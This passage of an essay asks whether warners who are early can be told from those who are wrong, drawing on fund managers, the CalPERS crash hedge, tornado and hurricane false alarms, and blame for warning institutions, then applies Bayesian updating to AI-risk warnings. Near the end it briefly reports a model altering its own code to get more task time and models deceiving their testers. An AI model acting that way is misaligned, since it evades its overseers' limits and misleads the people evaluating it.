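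Changing sides also paid better than holding out. A client who stayed in Quantum from January 1999 until late April 2000 would have gained about 5 percent, while one who stayed with Tiger had lost about a third by the end of February 2000. But a client who joined Quantum at the start of 2000, after its best months, was down 22 percent by late April.

### Cancelling the insurance

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, gave up a contrarian position because of its cost. In 2017 it hired two firms, Universa Investments and LongTail Alpha, to insure some of its shares against a crash. Their strategies lose a little money in most years and make a lot when share prices collapse, much like the long-term trade in Linnainmaa and Moreira's model. At its largest, Universa's position protected about $5 billion of CalPERS's roughly $200 billion in shares.

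In August 2019 a consultant reminded the CalPERS board that these investments would do badly in normal markets but might one day be up 1,000 percent. CalPERS gave Universa notice in October. Its new chief investment officer, Ben Meng, was sceptical of the strategy, though several of his staff argued for keeping it. CalPERS had closed the position by January 2020, weeks before share prices crashed in the pandemic. Universa told clients that its fund had gained 3,612 percent in March. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* put the missed payout at more than $1 billion.

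CalPERS still had part of its insurance because LongTail Alpha had persuaded Meng to wait until the end of March. That part brought in several hundred million dollars according to Bloomberg, or perhaps $150 million to $175 million according to Institutional Investor.

Whether cancelling was a mistake depends largely on the price of the insurance, which the two sides dispute. Meng put the price at 3 to 5 percent of the amount protected per year. In Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*, a Universa executive replied that his firm's insurance had cost 1 to 1.5 percent. Dean Curnutt, who advises institutions on such strategies, gave a general figure of 0.5 percent. The table applies each estimate to $5 billion of shares.

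| Whose estimate | Yearly cost, as a share of the amount protected | Yearly cost for $5 billion | Years of cost covered by a $1 billion payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curnutt | 0.5% | $25 million | 40 |
| Universa | 1–1.5% | $50–75 million | 13–20 |
| Meng | 3–5% | $150–250 million | 4–7 |

CalPERS wanted to guard against crashes like those of 1987, 2001 and 2008. Including 2020, these came about 11 years apart on average. If the insurance had paid out as well in every crash as it did in 2020, it would have been worth buying at Universa's price but not at Meng's. It would have paid less in some of them, because this kind of insurance works best when prices fall suddenly. But a dollar received during a crash is worth more than usual, because it can buy cheap shares.

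Meng mainly defended himself by warning against outcome bias, which he called "resulting bias". He said he would make the same decision again, according to a board meeting transcript published by CalPERS (2020). He was right that one crash isn't enough to judge whether the insurance was worth buying.

He then relied on results himself, telling the board that other protective investments, mainly government bonds and a less volatile mix of shares, had saved the fund more than $11 billion during the crash. But CalPERS had made those investments in 2018, so it would have saved the $11 billion whether or not it kept Universa. Nassim Taleb, an adviser to Universa, objected that the same investments would have cost the fund $30 billion in earlier years, though he had an interest in the argument too.

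The way CalPERS measured performance also counted against the insurance. Institutional Investor's sources said that the fund compared the insurance with the benchmark for the whole portfolio, so in a good year it looked like a wasted fee. Funders could make the same mistake with an organisation that prepares for rare disasters. But the CalPERS case is weak evidence that correct contrarians fail, because Universa stayed in business after losing this client, and it had sold insurance against a crash at an unknown date rather than predicting that one would come in 2020.

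### Bears who were wrong

People tell these stories because the crash came. They also tell the story of Michael Burry, whose investors tried to leave before his bet against American mortgages paid off. A manager who bets against a boom that never ends also loses his clients, but his story rarely becomes well known. Famous cases therefore can't show how often contrarians are right, or how often the ones who are right fail.

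A better approach is to start with the booms and count how many ended badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points, and found 40. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40 percent or more within the next two years. The other 19 included health care, whose shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65 percent a year for three more years.

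Someone who had predicted a crash in each of the 40 booms would have been wrong almost half the time. Profiting from those predictions would have been harder still, because average returns after the booms were about the same as the market's. Even when a crash came, prices first rose another 30 percent over six months, on average. The 40 cases are not fully independent, since four belong to the technology bubble. A more selective sceptic could have done better, because booms with sharply rising volatility and many new share issues were more likely to end in a crash.

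Evidence on bearish investors is also discouraging. Choi, Pearson and Sandy (2016), in *A First Glimpse into the Short Side of Hedge Funds*, found that hedge funds' short positions made money if the funds closed them within five trading days, but positions held longer were not profitable on average. Some of those longer positions may have been meant to reduce risk, but the result gives little support to the idea that patient sceptics are usually right in the end.

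Funds that mainly bet on falling prices have become very rare. According to an article reproduced by Trading Game, they made up only 17 of 8,431 hedge funds, and investors withdrew more than $1.3 billion from them in 2014. Many had bet against the carmaker Tesla, whose shares rose more than 600 percent in under two years and later rose much further. The managers who lost clients over Tesla had much the same experience as Robertson, except that no crash later proved them right.

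Vindication can also be brief. Mutual and exchange-traded funds that bet against the market made very large gains when it crashed in March 2020. But according to *Short funds' moment in the sun is over*, most had lost those gains by the end of May, and only a handful were still up for the year.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argued that people who correctly predict extreme events may be worse forecasters than those who miss them. It based this on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of published economic forecasts. Warwick Business School gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to foresee a jump in inflation, who had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous forecasting rounds.

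Suppose, for example, that a crash occurs in one year out of ten, and that careful and reckless forecasters are equally common. A careful forecaster predicts 20 percent of crashes and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet years. A reckless one predicts a crash in half of all years, more or less at random. When a crash comes, half of the reckless forecasters will have predicted it, compared with a fifth of the careful ones, so about 71 percent of those who got it right will be reckless. Only someone who had kept a record of the forecasters' false alarms could tell which ones were reckless.

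The finding applies to people who predict that an extreme event will happen, not to those who give it a low probability.

### Contrarians who lasted

Some contrarians were right and kept their businesses. Omega Advisors, one of the five largest managers that Brunnermeier and Nagel studied, also held few technology shares and kept managing clients' money until 2018. Martinson (2000), in *Tiger predicts hi-tech collapse*, noted that Warren Buffett had missed the technology boom too. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, survived easily because shareholders who lost patience could sell their shares to someone else but could not withdraw money from the company.

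The economist Robert Shiller had less to lose than any of them, because he was a professor at Yale with no clients to withdraw their money. He drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. He faced some mockery for being early, but he later shared a Nobel prize.

These examples can't show how often correct contrarians survive long enough to be proved right. Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete monthly records of clients' deposits and withdrawals for only two funds, Quantum and Jaguar, and they describe their work as closer to a clinical study than a formal test. Tiger's case shows that clients can leave a manager shortly before he is proved right, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

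Grantham's firm, GMO, came closer to the limit. By his account, it bet against both the Japanese bubble of the 1980s and the technology bubble two to three years early. He estimated that clients normally put up with about three years of bad results, though new clients may leave a year sooner and a good relationship can add a year, or in exceptional cases two. He credited GMO's survival to waiting for extreme prices before betting heavily, diversifying and never borrowing, though he admitted that it had not always waited long enough or diversified as well as it could. Firms that followed the same rules and failed are less likely to have published their advice.

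About twenty years after the technology bubble, GMO's head of asset allocation, Ben Inker, told clients that the firm's latest run of poor results had lasted over ten years, compared with five in the 1990s. He argued that the opportunities were again extraordinary, but admitted that clients' patience was "wearing thin", as Institutional Investor's *GMO Is Feeling Pain Reminiscent of the Late 1990s* reported. GMO's success in 2000 gave clients some reason to believe him, but they could not tell from it whether the firm was early again or wrong this time. Safety organisations may have to ask for even more patience, because a warning about AI can remain unresolved for decades. Grantham estimated that even the most loyal clients would leave after five years.

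## When nothing happens, do people stop listening or blame the warner?

People who lose patience with a weather service can't leave it as clients can leave a fund manager, but they can ignore its next warning or blame the officials who issued the last one. Researchers have studied the first reaction mostly in people threatened by storms, because forecasters warn of storms often and the outcome is clear within hours or days.

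Specialists disagree about whether this research shows that false alarms make people less responsive to warnings. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick wrote in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond properly, as long as people understand the basis for the warning. But the UCL Warning Research Centre wrote in *False alarms and near misses* (2023) that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act.

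### Tornadoes

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This proportion, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where it is higher.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares the casualties of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, after adjusting for differences such as the tornado's strength. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly an area's typical distance from the average), deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. These differences are large, but casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people stop listening. Simmons and Sutter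 did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons their comparison missed.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning, and 804 people told them what they had done. People were less likely to have protected themselves where the false-alarm ratio was higher. The estimates imply that a ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio cuts the odds of taking shelter, rather than doing nothing, by about 39 percent.

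Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to interview took part. A more serious weakness is that everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 counties. If people in a few of those counties were casual about tornadoes for some other reason, the result could look like a false-alarm effect.

The people interviewed also seemed unaware of the false alarms. Asked to rate how frequent they were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. People's impressions of the false-alarm rate also did not predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false, or why. People could have got into the habit of staying put without keeping count, but they could hardly have lost faith over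 false alarms they never noticed.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, which found no such effect. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported acting on a past warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44 percent said it would make them more critical of it, so at least a few people said both.

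One possible explanation is that these counties were too much alike. Their average false-alarm ratio was about 88 percent, and about 30 percent of the respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. But the surveys were large enough that, taken at face value, their margins of error rule out an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues found. The two studies also differ in that Trainor and colleagues asked about an event in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on paid participants' memories, which could be much older. Randomly exposing some people to more false alarms than others would settle the matter, but neither team could do that.

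### Hurricanes

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran, interviewing residents at the entrances of large shops. Of those they interviewed in South Carolina, 42 percent had left home for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, the stronger storm. The strength of the second storm more than offset any reluctance caused by the first false alarm. Only a few of those who said they would stay at home next time mentioned false alarms, and the largest group thought their homes were safe.

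Three years and several near misses later, Hurricane Floyd approached the same coast. Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, found that 64 percent of the 536 households they telephoned had evacuated, the highest rate in the state since 1989. They had also followed 123 residents of one county through the series of storms. In this group, 38 percent evacuated for Bertha, 46 percent for Fran, 44 percent for Bonnie in 1998 and 84 percent for Floyd, which had by far the fastest winds. People who agree to answer repeated surveys about hurricanes may be unusually worried about them. Still, their decisions followed the strength of the storm much more closely than the number of earlier false alarms.

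Dow nevertheless concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Many people in the 1996 survey said their next decision would depend on circumstances, but fewer than 2 percent of this group said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials. They preferred to watch the Weather Channel and judge for themselves. Dow had no measure of how people regarded officials before Bertha, so the survey can't show whether officials' standing had fallen. But it does suggest that people can keep taking a danger seriously while paying little attention to a particular institution that warns of it. A safety organisation could lose its influence this way even if public concern about AI stayed high.

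People can also become less responsive without a false alarm. Harvard researchers asked residents of high-risk coastal counties in eight southern states whether they would obey an order to leave before a major hurricane. The proportion who said they would not rose from 23 percent in 2006 to 31 percent in 2007, according to Claims Journal's *One-Third on Coast Will Resist Evacuation, Says Harvard Survey* (2007). Robert Blendon, a Harvard professor quoted by the Harvard Gazette (2007), thought people were growing less willing to leave as more time passed since the severe hurricanes of 2005. The two surveys fit that explanation but can't establish it.

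### Salting imaginary roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people experience. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), about 350 students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated nights, the student saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to spend $1,000 to salt the roads. If the roads froze without salt, the company paid a $5,000 penalty.

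A manager who wants to lose as little money as possible should pay for a precaution whenever

chance of the bad event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

Here that means salting whenever the chance of frost is above 20 percent. When this rule advises salting, the night usually turns out mild, because a night with a 25 percent chance of frost is worth salting for but probably won't freeze. LeClerc and Joslyn gave different groups of students advice based on different thresholds. In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means that the choices of students who saw the advice matched it no more closely than those of students who didn't.

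| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Share of its alarms that were false | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Students' trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose a little as false alarms became rarer, but compliance was low with both the most cautious advice, which gave too many false alarms, and the least cautious, which missed more than half of the freezing nights. There was no significant difference between the two middle thresholds. Telling students the probability of frost along with the advice helped more than changing the threshold from 20 to 30 percent.

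The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* presented an experiment as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. The experiment supports the narrower claim that advice loses influence when it is wrong very often in either direction.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) used a similar game with 240 students and 100 rounds. A flat recommendation to abandon the usual choice lost more influence after false alarms than a stated probability did. Bolton and Katok attributed this to the recommendation's false certainty.

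The students could easily notice false alarms because they learned the result of each round at once and had little other information. A family in Alabama may never find out whether there was a tornado ten miles away, and it can also look out of the window, turn on the television or call a neighbour. The stakes differ too. If sheltering takes twenty minutes and a direct hit could kill the family, then under the rule above they should shelter even if nine warnings in ten are false. People who keep responding to tornado warnings are therefore behaving sensibly, whether or not they have any idea how many are false.

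A false alarm may make people check before they act, and a study that only measures whether they acted could easily miss this. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 55 percent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Carnation, a small city in Washington state, lies below a dam whose siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that if it sounded again she would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, a delay that could kill her if the dam had failed.

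### From many alarms to one

People who live with tornado warnings have dozens of past outcomes to learn from, even if they learn little. Nobody can work out a false-alarm ratio for warnings of an AI catastrophe, because most of those warnings are still unresolved. Everyone also agrees that tornadoes kill people, and a quiet year gives nobody a reason to doubt it. A year without an AI catastrophe, however, may strengthen the doubts of people who were never sure that advanced AI was dangerous.

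AI warnings also differ from tornado warnings in how much it costs to respond. A family can shelter from a tornado for almost nothing, but a government that heeded a warning about AI might have to hold back one of its largest industries. Credibility matters more when the response is expensive. Suppose a precaution costs 1 percent as much as the disaster it would prevent. People should take it whether they put the chance of disaster at 30 percent or 15 percent. If it costs 20 percent as much, they should take it at 30 percent but not at 15 percent. Even a false-alarm effect too weak to stop many people from sheltering from a tornado could therefore change a government's decision about AI.

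So the storm studies can't rule out that safety organisations will lose their audience if they warn about AI prematurely. But the studies give reason to doubt that this happens automatically, since people in South Carolina evacuated in record numbers after a run of near misses.

The tornado interviews also show that people care about why a warning failed. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. But 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few said forecasters had lied to them. People who think of false alarms in the second way may want to blame whoever issued the warning, as well as ignore the next one.

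### The fear of blame

Floyd also came ashore in North Carolina. South Carolinians had supported the evacuation, but some drivers needed more than 15 hours to travel 100 miles. Residents were furious about the traffic, and the governor apologised.

In New Zealand the argument has become political. Eaves and colleagues report that several councils in Hawke's Bay declared states of emergency before a cyclone in April 2026, but one mayor refused to do so and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Two months later, hundreds of people in Wellington left their homes because huge waves were forecast. The waves came but did little damage, and journalists and social media users asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves and colleagues think "institutional trust fatigue" is a better name for this than warning fatigue.

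In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with a total of 5,342 participants to test whether people keep quiet because they expect to be blamed in this way.

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half would give the warning under their own names and half anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. The prospect of blame made people more hesitant, but even the public group leaned toward warning on average, scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

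People feared blame more when the danger was unlikely. In Study 2, 539 Americans considered a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million, which makes the expected deaths about equal. Those given the unlikely storm were slightly more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names off the warning, averaging 3.67 compared with 3.24. For both storms, 381 Chinese participants were more willing to pay than the Americans. In Study 3, 498 elected local officials in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. They also preferred anonymity more strongly when the loss was large but unlikely.

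In Study 4, Caviola and colleagues asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government, over the next five years, about two AI risks that deserved equal preparation. The researchers' worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the severe but unlikely risk and 2.96 for the milder but likely one. One would expect this from Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory of herding, since an expert who warns of an improbable event will probably look wrong. The essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests that people who see real risks from AI are probably already keeping quiet for this reason, but gives no data.

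The fear of being blamed seems justified. Study 8 tested for outcome bias by asking people to assess someone's decision to warn. They thought the decision less justifiable if the danger had not materialised, even though the warner had the same information in both cases. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake, even though part of their job is to decide whether people acted reasonably on what they knew at the time.

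These scenarios were all hypothetical. Nobody in Study 2 gave up any income, and an AI researcher who worries about criticism may still publish the warning. In the studies of storms and AI, the less likely danger was also the more severe one, so participants may have feared ridicule for making an enormous claim rather than an improbable one. Study 1 also gave participants the 5 percent figure, whereas real experts have to defend their own estimates against colleagues who reject them.

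The scenarios also leave out the rewards of warning. A real warner may gain attention, grants and the respect of people who share her concern. Someone at a safety organisation works among colleagues who expect her to speak, so her reputation may suffer if she stays silent. Caviola and colleagues provide good evidence that the fear of blame is common, but not that it has kept any particular warning from the public.

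### Three institutions that spoke

In February 1976 an unfamiliar strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected about 230 others. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme. The virus had never spread beyond the base. The vaccine appeared to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

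In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from his post. Califano also commissioned a history of the programme from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard, published as *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). By their account, some of the government's advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent. In his memorandum to his superiors, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" but gave no number. His superior then told the White House that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for committing to the whole programme in March instead of making the vaccine first and waiting for more evidence before using it.

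Sencer's removal is not a clean example of punishment for a false alarm, though it is often cited as one. The vaccine had injured people, which a warning alone does not do, and a new administration was free to choose its own officials. Sencer did not come to regret speaking. In 2006 he and a former colleague, Donald Millar, wrote that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. His old agency supported another mass influenza vaccination in 2009.

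In May 1982 the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard for the area around Mammoth Lakes, a Californian ski resort. Strong earthquakes had shaken the area two years earlier, and the ground had since risen by about 25 centimetres. A notice was the lowest of the Survey's three levels of alert. Residents learned of it from the Los Angeles Times before the Survey had briefed local officials. No eruption followed. Residents blamed the Survey for a slump in tourism and house prices, and some called it the "US Guessing Society".

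They were only partly right about the damage. Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990), in *Earthquake and Volcano Hazard Notices*, found that the warnings had affected investment and what owners thought their homes were worth, but not the number of visitors. The country was also in recession in 1982. The warning did have some of its intended effect, since the authorities built a second road out of town, the Mammoth Scenic Loop, in case of an eruption.

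In 1983 the Survey abolished its two lower levels of alert and kept only the formal warning. This removed the category that had caused the trouble, but it also removed a way to tell the public about a real but far from certain danger. The uproar at Mammoth Lakes may have been the reason, though the scale had confused journalists and would have been worth simplifying anyway. By the 1990s the Survey had a new graded system of alerts for the same area.

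In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic. The virus spread around the world, but it was much milder than many governments had prepared for. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated the true number at between 150,000 and 575,000. Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing needless alarm and wasting public money, and the medical journal *BMJ* reported that some WHO advisers had financial ties to drug companies.

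The WHO asked an outside committee to review its actions. The chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the history of the 1976 programme. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for having no good way to describe a pandemic's severity. In 2012 member states gave a second term to Margaret Chan, the director-general who had made the declaration.

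### Did 2009 delay the alarm over Ebola?

Many commentators have argued that the WHO was slow to raise the alarm over Ebola in 2014 because it had been criticized over influenza. If so, this would be strong evidence that blame for one warning can suppress the next. Guinea reported its outbreak in March 2014. By the end of that month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic unprecedented, while a WHO spokesman stressed that it was still small. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died.

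The timing fits the claim, but the documents from the period give it little direct support. In 2015 the Associated Press published extracts from internal emails and memos showing that senior officials had discussed an emergency declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Those worries would apply whether or not the danger turned out to be real. However, officials who were afraid of another embarrassment might not have put that in writing.

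The delay has several other explanations. Every earlier Ebola outbreak had been far smaller, and in the spring of 2014 this one seemed for a while to be fading. The WHO had also cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reported in 2015 that the organisation was slow to make decisions and tended to react to emergencies instead of anticipating them.

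The strongest evidence against the claim is that the WHO declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, so criticism over influenza had evidently not made it unwilling to declare any emergency. Polio was an easier case, because governments had already spent decades trying to eradicate it and few would object to a declaration. The memory of 2009 may have added to the hesitation over Ebola, where a declaration was more likely to cause offence, but nobody has shown that the WHO would have acted sooner without that memory.

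On balance, there is better evidence that warners become reluctant to speak than that the public stops listening. The tornado studies contradict one another, and the hurricane surveys show little sign of a false-alarm effect. Caviola and colleagues found fear of blame in every group of potential warners they tested, and the three institutions did face blame. But there is little evidence that this fear leads to silence, since all three went on to issue other warnings.

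Tornado forecasting is the clearest case of warners changing their behaviour, and they did it to keep people listening rather than to avoid blame. In April 2011 tornadoes killed about 250 people in Alabama despite good forecasts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have since tried to reduce false alarms, even at the risk of missing storms, in the hope that people will heed the remaining warnings. Lim and colleagues instead advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure. If they are right, forecasters have been holding back warnings to prevent a loss of attention that was not happening.

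## How can a supporter tell a warner who is early from one who is wrong?

A donor to a safety organisation has only a warning and a growing number of years in which the event has not happened, with no false-alarm ratio to consult. Those years count against the warning, and the donor can work out how much from what the warner said at the start.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a donor begins by giving the warning a chance π of being sound. If it is sound, catastrophe has a constant hazard rate of λ per year. If it is not, the hazard is zero. The chance of getting through t years unharmed is then e^(−λt) in the first case and 1 in the second. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the donor's belief after t quiet years:

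belief = π·e^(−λt) ÷ (π·e^(−λt) + 1 − π)

If nothing has happened yet, the probability that the warner is early rather than wrong is a fraction. The numerator is the probability that the warning is sound and nothing has happened yet. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the warning was never sound.

The table starts each time from a belief of 50 percent and assumes that the hazard stays the same throughout.

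| What the warner said | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years (λ ≈ 0.01) | 50% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| About 10% every year (λ = 0.1) | 48% | 43% | 27% | 12% |
| 90% within three years (λ ≈ 0.77) | 32% | 9% | under 0.1% | 0% |

The boldest claim falls to 9 percent in three years. The claim in the middle row falls to 38 percent after five years and takes 23 years to reach 9 percent. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is similar to the top row, so a donor who abandons him after three quiet years is doing so for some reason other than the evidence.

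The formula needs a starting probability, so two donors can apply it correctly and still disagree. After ten quiet years at λ = 0.1, a donor who began 90 percent confident in the warning is still 77 percent confident, while one who began at 10 percent is down to 4 percent. Quiet years also do little to distinguish a warner who puts the risk at 1 percent a year from a sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent, because both expect most decades to pass without incident.

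Small yearly probabilities are easy to misjudge. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of at least one war in T years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^T, which comes to 63 percent over a century. People who average the yearly figures get 1 percent, and people who add them up get 100 percent. People more often underestimate how fast risk accumulates. A donor who does so will think a warning of 1 percent a year is trivial, and may then be surprised that ten quiet years are only weak evidence against it.

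### When the danger grows

A constant hazard suits asteroids better than AI. Most warnings about AI concern systems more capable than the ones that exist, so the hazard should rise as capability does. The formula still works if the donor replaces λt with the cumulative hazard, the sum of all the hazard so far. The table compares a hazard that stays at 0.1 a year with one that starts at 0.001 and doubles every year. (The rate can eventually pass 1, as a speed can; the chance of catastrophe within a year cannot.)

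| Quiet years | Belief if the hazard is constant | Belief if the hazard doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 8 | 31% | 44% |
| 10 | 27% | 26% |
| 12 | 23% | 2% |

A rising hazard justifies patience with a warner, but only for a limited time. For most of a decade, the second warner can fairly tell donors that the absence of the predicted harm is almost no evidence against him. Two years after that, the same reasoning nearly refutes him.

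The source of the danger also affects what a donor should count as evidence against a warning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of proposals to slow AI down, separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it builds up only as capability grows. If most of the danger is step hazard, a year without disaster is good evidence against a warning if AI advanced rapidly that year, but little evidence if AI stood still.

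Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and lasts 18 months if development continues at full speed. It uses a 75 percent chance of losing control during that period, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A donor who thought that claim had a 50 percent chance of being right should lower that to 20 percent if the 18 months passed safely. The years before full automation would not count against the claim, however long the group had been warning. If developers had spent the 18 months on safety research, with the success Gan allows for under one policy, the chance of catastrophe would have been 8 percent, and a safe outcome would lower the donor's confidence in the claim only to 48 percent.

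Capability milestones test both the claim that AI will reach some level and the claim that AI at that level is dangerous, which people often conflate. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given that outcome an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, had given it 2.3 percent. The result favours the specialists' view of the pace of AI by a factor of nearly four, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine that can do olympiad mathematics will harm anybody. If a warner had expected disaster at that level, its absence would count against her.

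Donors can also check their own consistency. *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains that nobody can coherently be more than 50 percent confident that the probability they assign to something will later double. Imagine a foundation that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent but says it would put it at 30 percent if AI could run a research project unaided. If the foundation is 80 percent sure that AI will soon be able to do this, its estimate should already be at least 24 percent. It would be ignoring what it already expects if it waited for the milestone before taking the warning seriously.

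### The argument from absence

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that the lack of evidence for the warnings counts against them. He started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to improve its own design would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers added that the resulting machine would probably have lethal goals. El Louadi found no sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that resists correction. He concluded that, after sixty years, this "persistent absence" requires "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

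This is a better argument than pointing out that everyone is still alive, because the early stages of a catastrophe should be visible before the catastrophe itself. It also requires the premise that a sound warning would have led people to expect those early stages by 2025. If a donor thinks a sound warning made them 80 percent likely by then, their absence should lower her confidence in the warning from 50 percent to 17 percent. If she thinks it made them only 10 percent likely, her confidence should fall to 47 percent. El Louadi gives no such probability. Most of the sixty years he cites are not evidence either way, because the computers of 1965 or 1995 could not have redesigned themselves whether or not later ones will. Those years do count against Good's timing, because Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

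His recent evidence deserves more weight. He notes that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that performance rose smoothly with computing power. That is good evidence that no explosion had begun. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. This evidence is much weaker, because scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models get close.

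The main difficulty is that El Louadi asks to see sustained, open-ended self-improvement, which would be the intelligence explosion itself rather than an early sign of it. Milder versions of his phenomena already existed when he wrote. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions a model from the company Sakana that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic that deceived the people testing them, though it acknowledges that nobody knows whether those models were really scheming or role-playing. About eight months after El Louadi's paper, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. His argument gave readers in 2025 a fair reason to doubt that catastrophe was a year or two away, but they would have to redo it for each new generation of models.

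### A century of failed alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls a British prime minister who declared after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Alarm about Japan, China and terrorism followed, and Mueller thinks alarmists now have only AI left to warn about.

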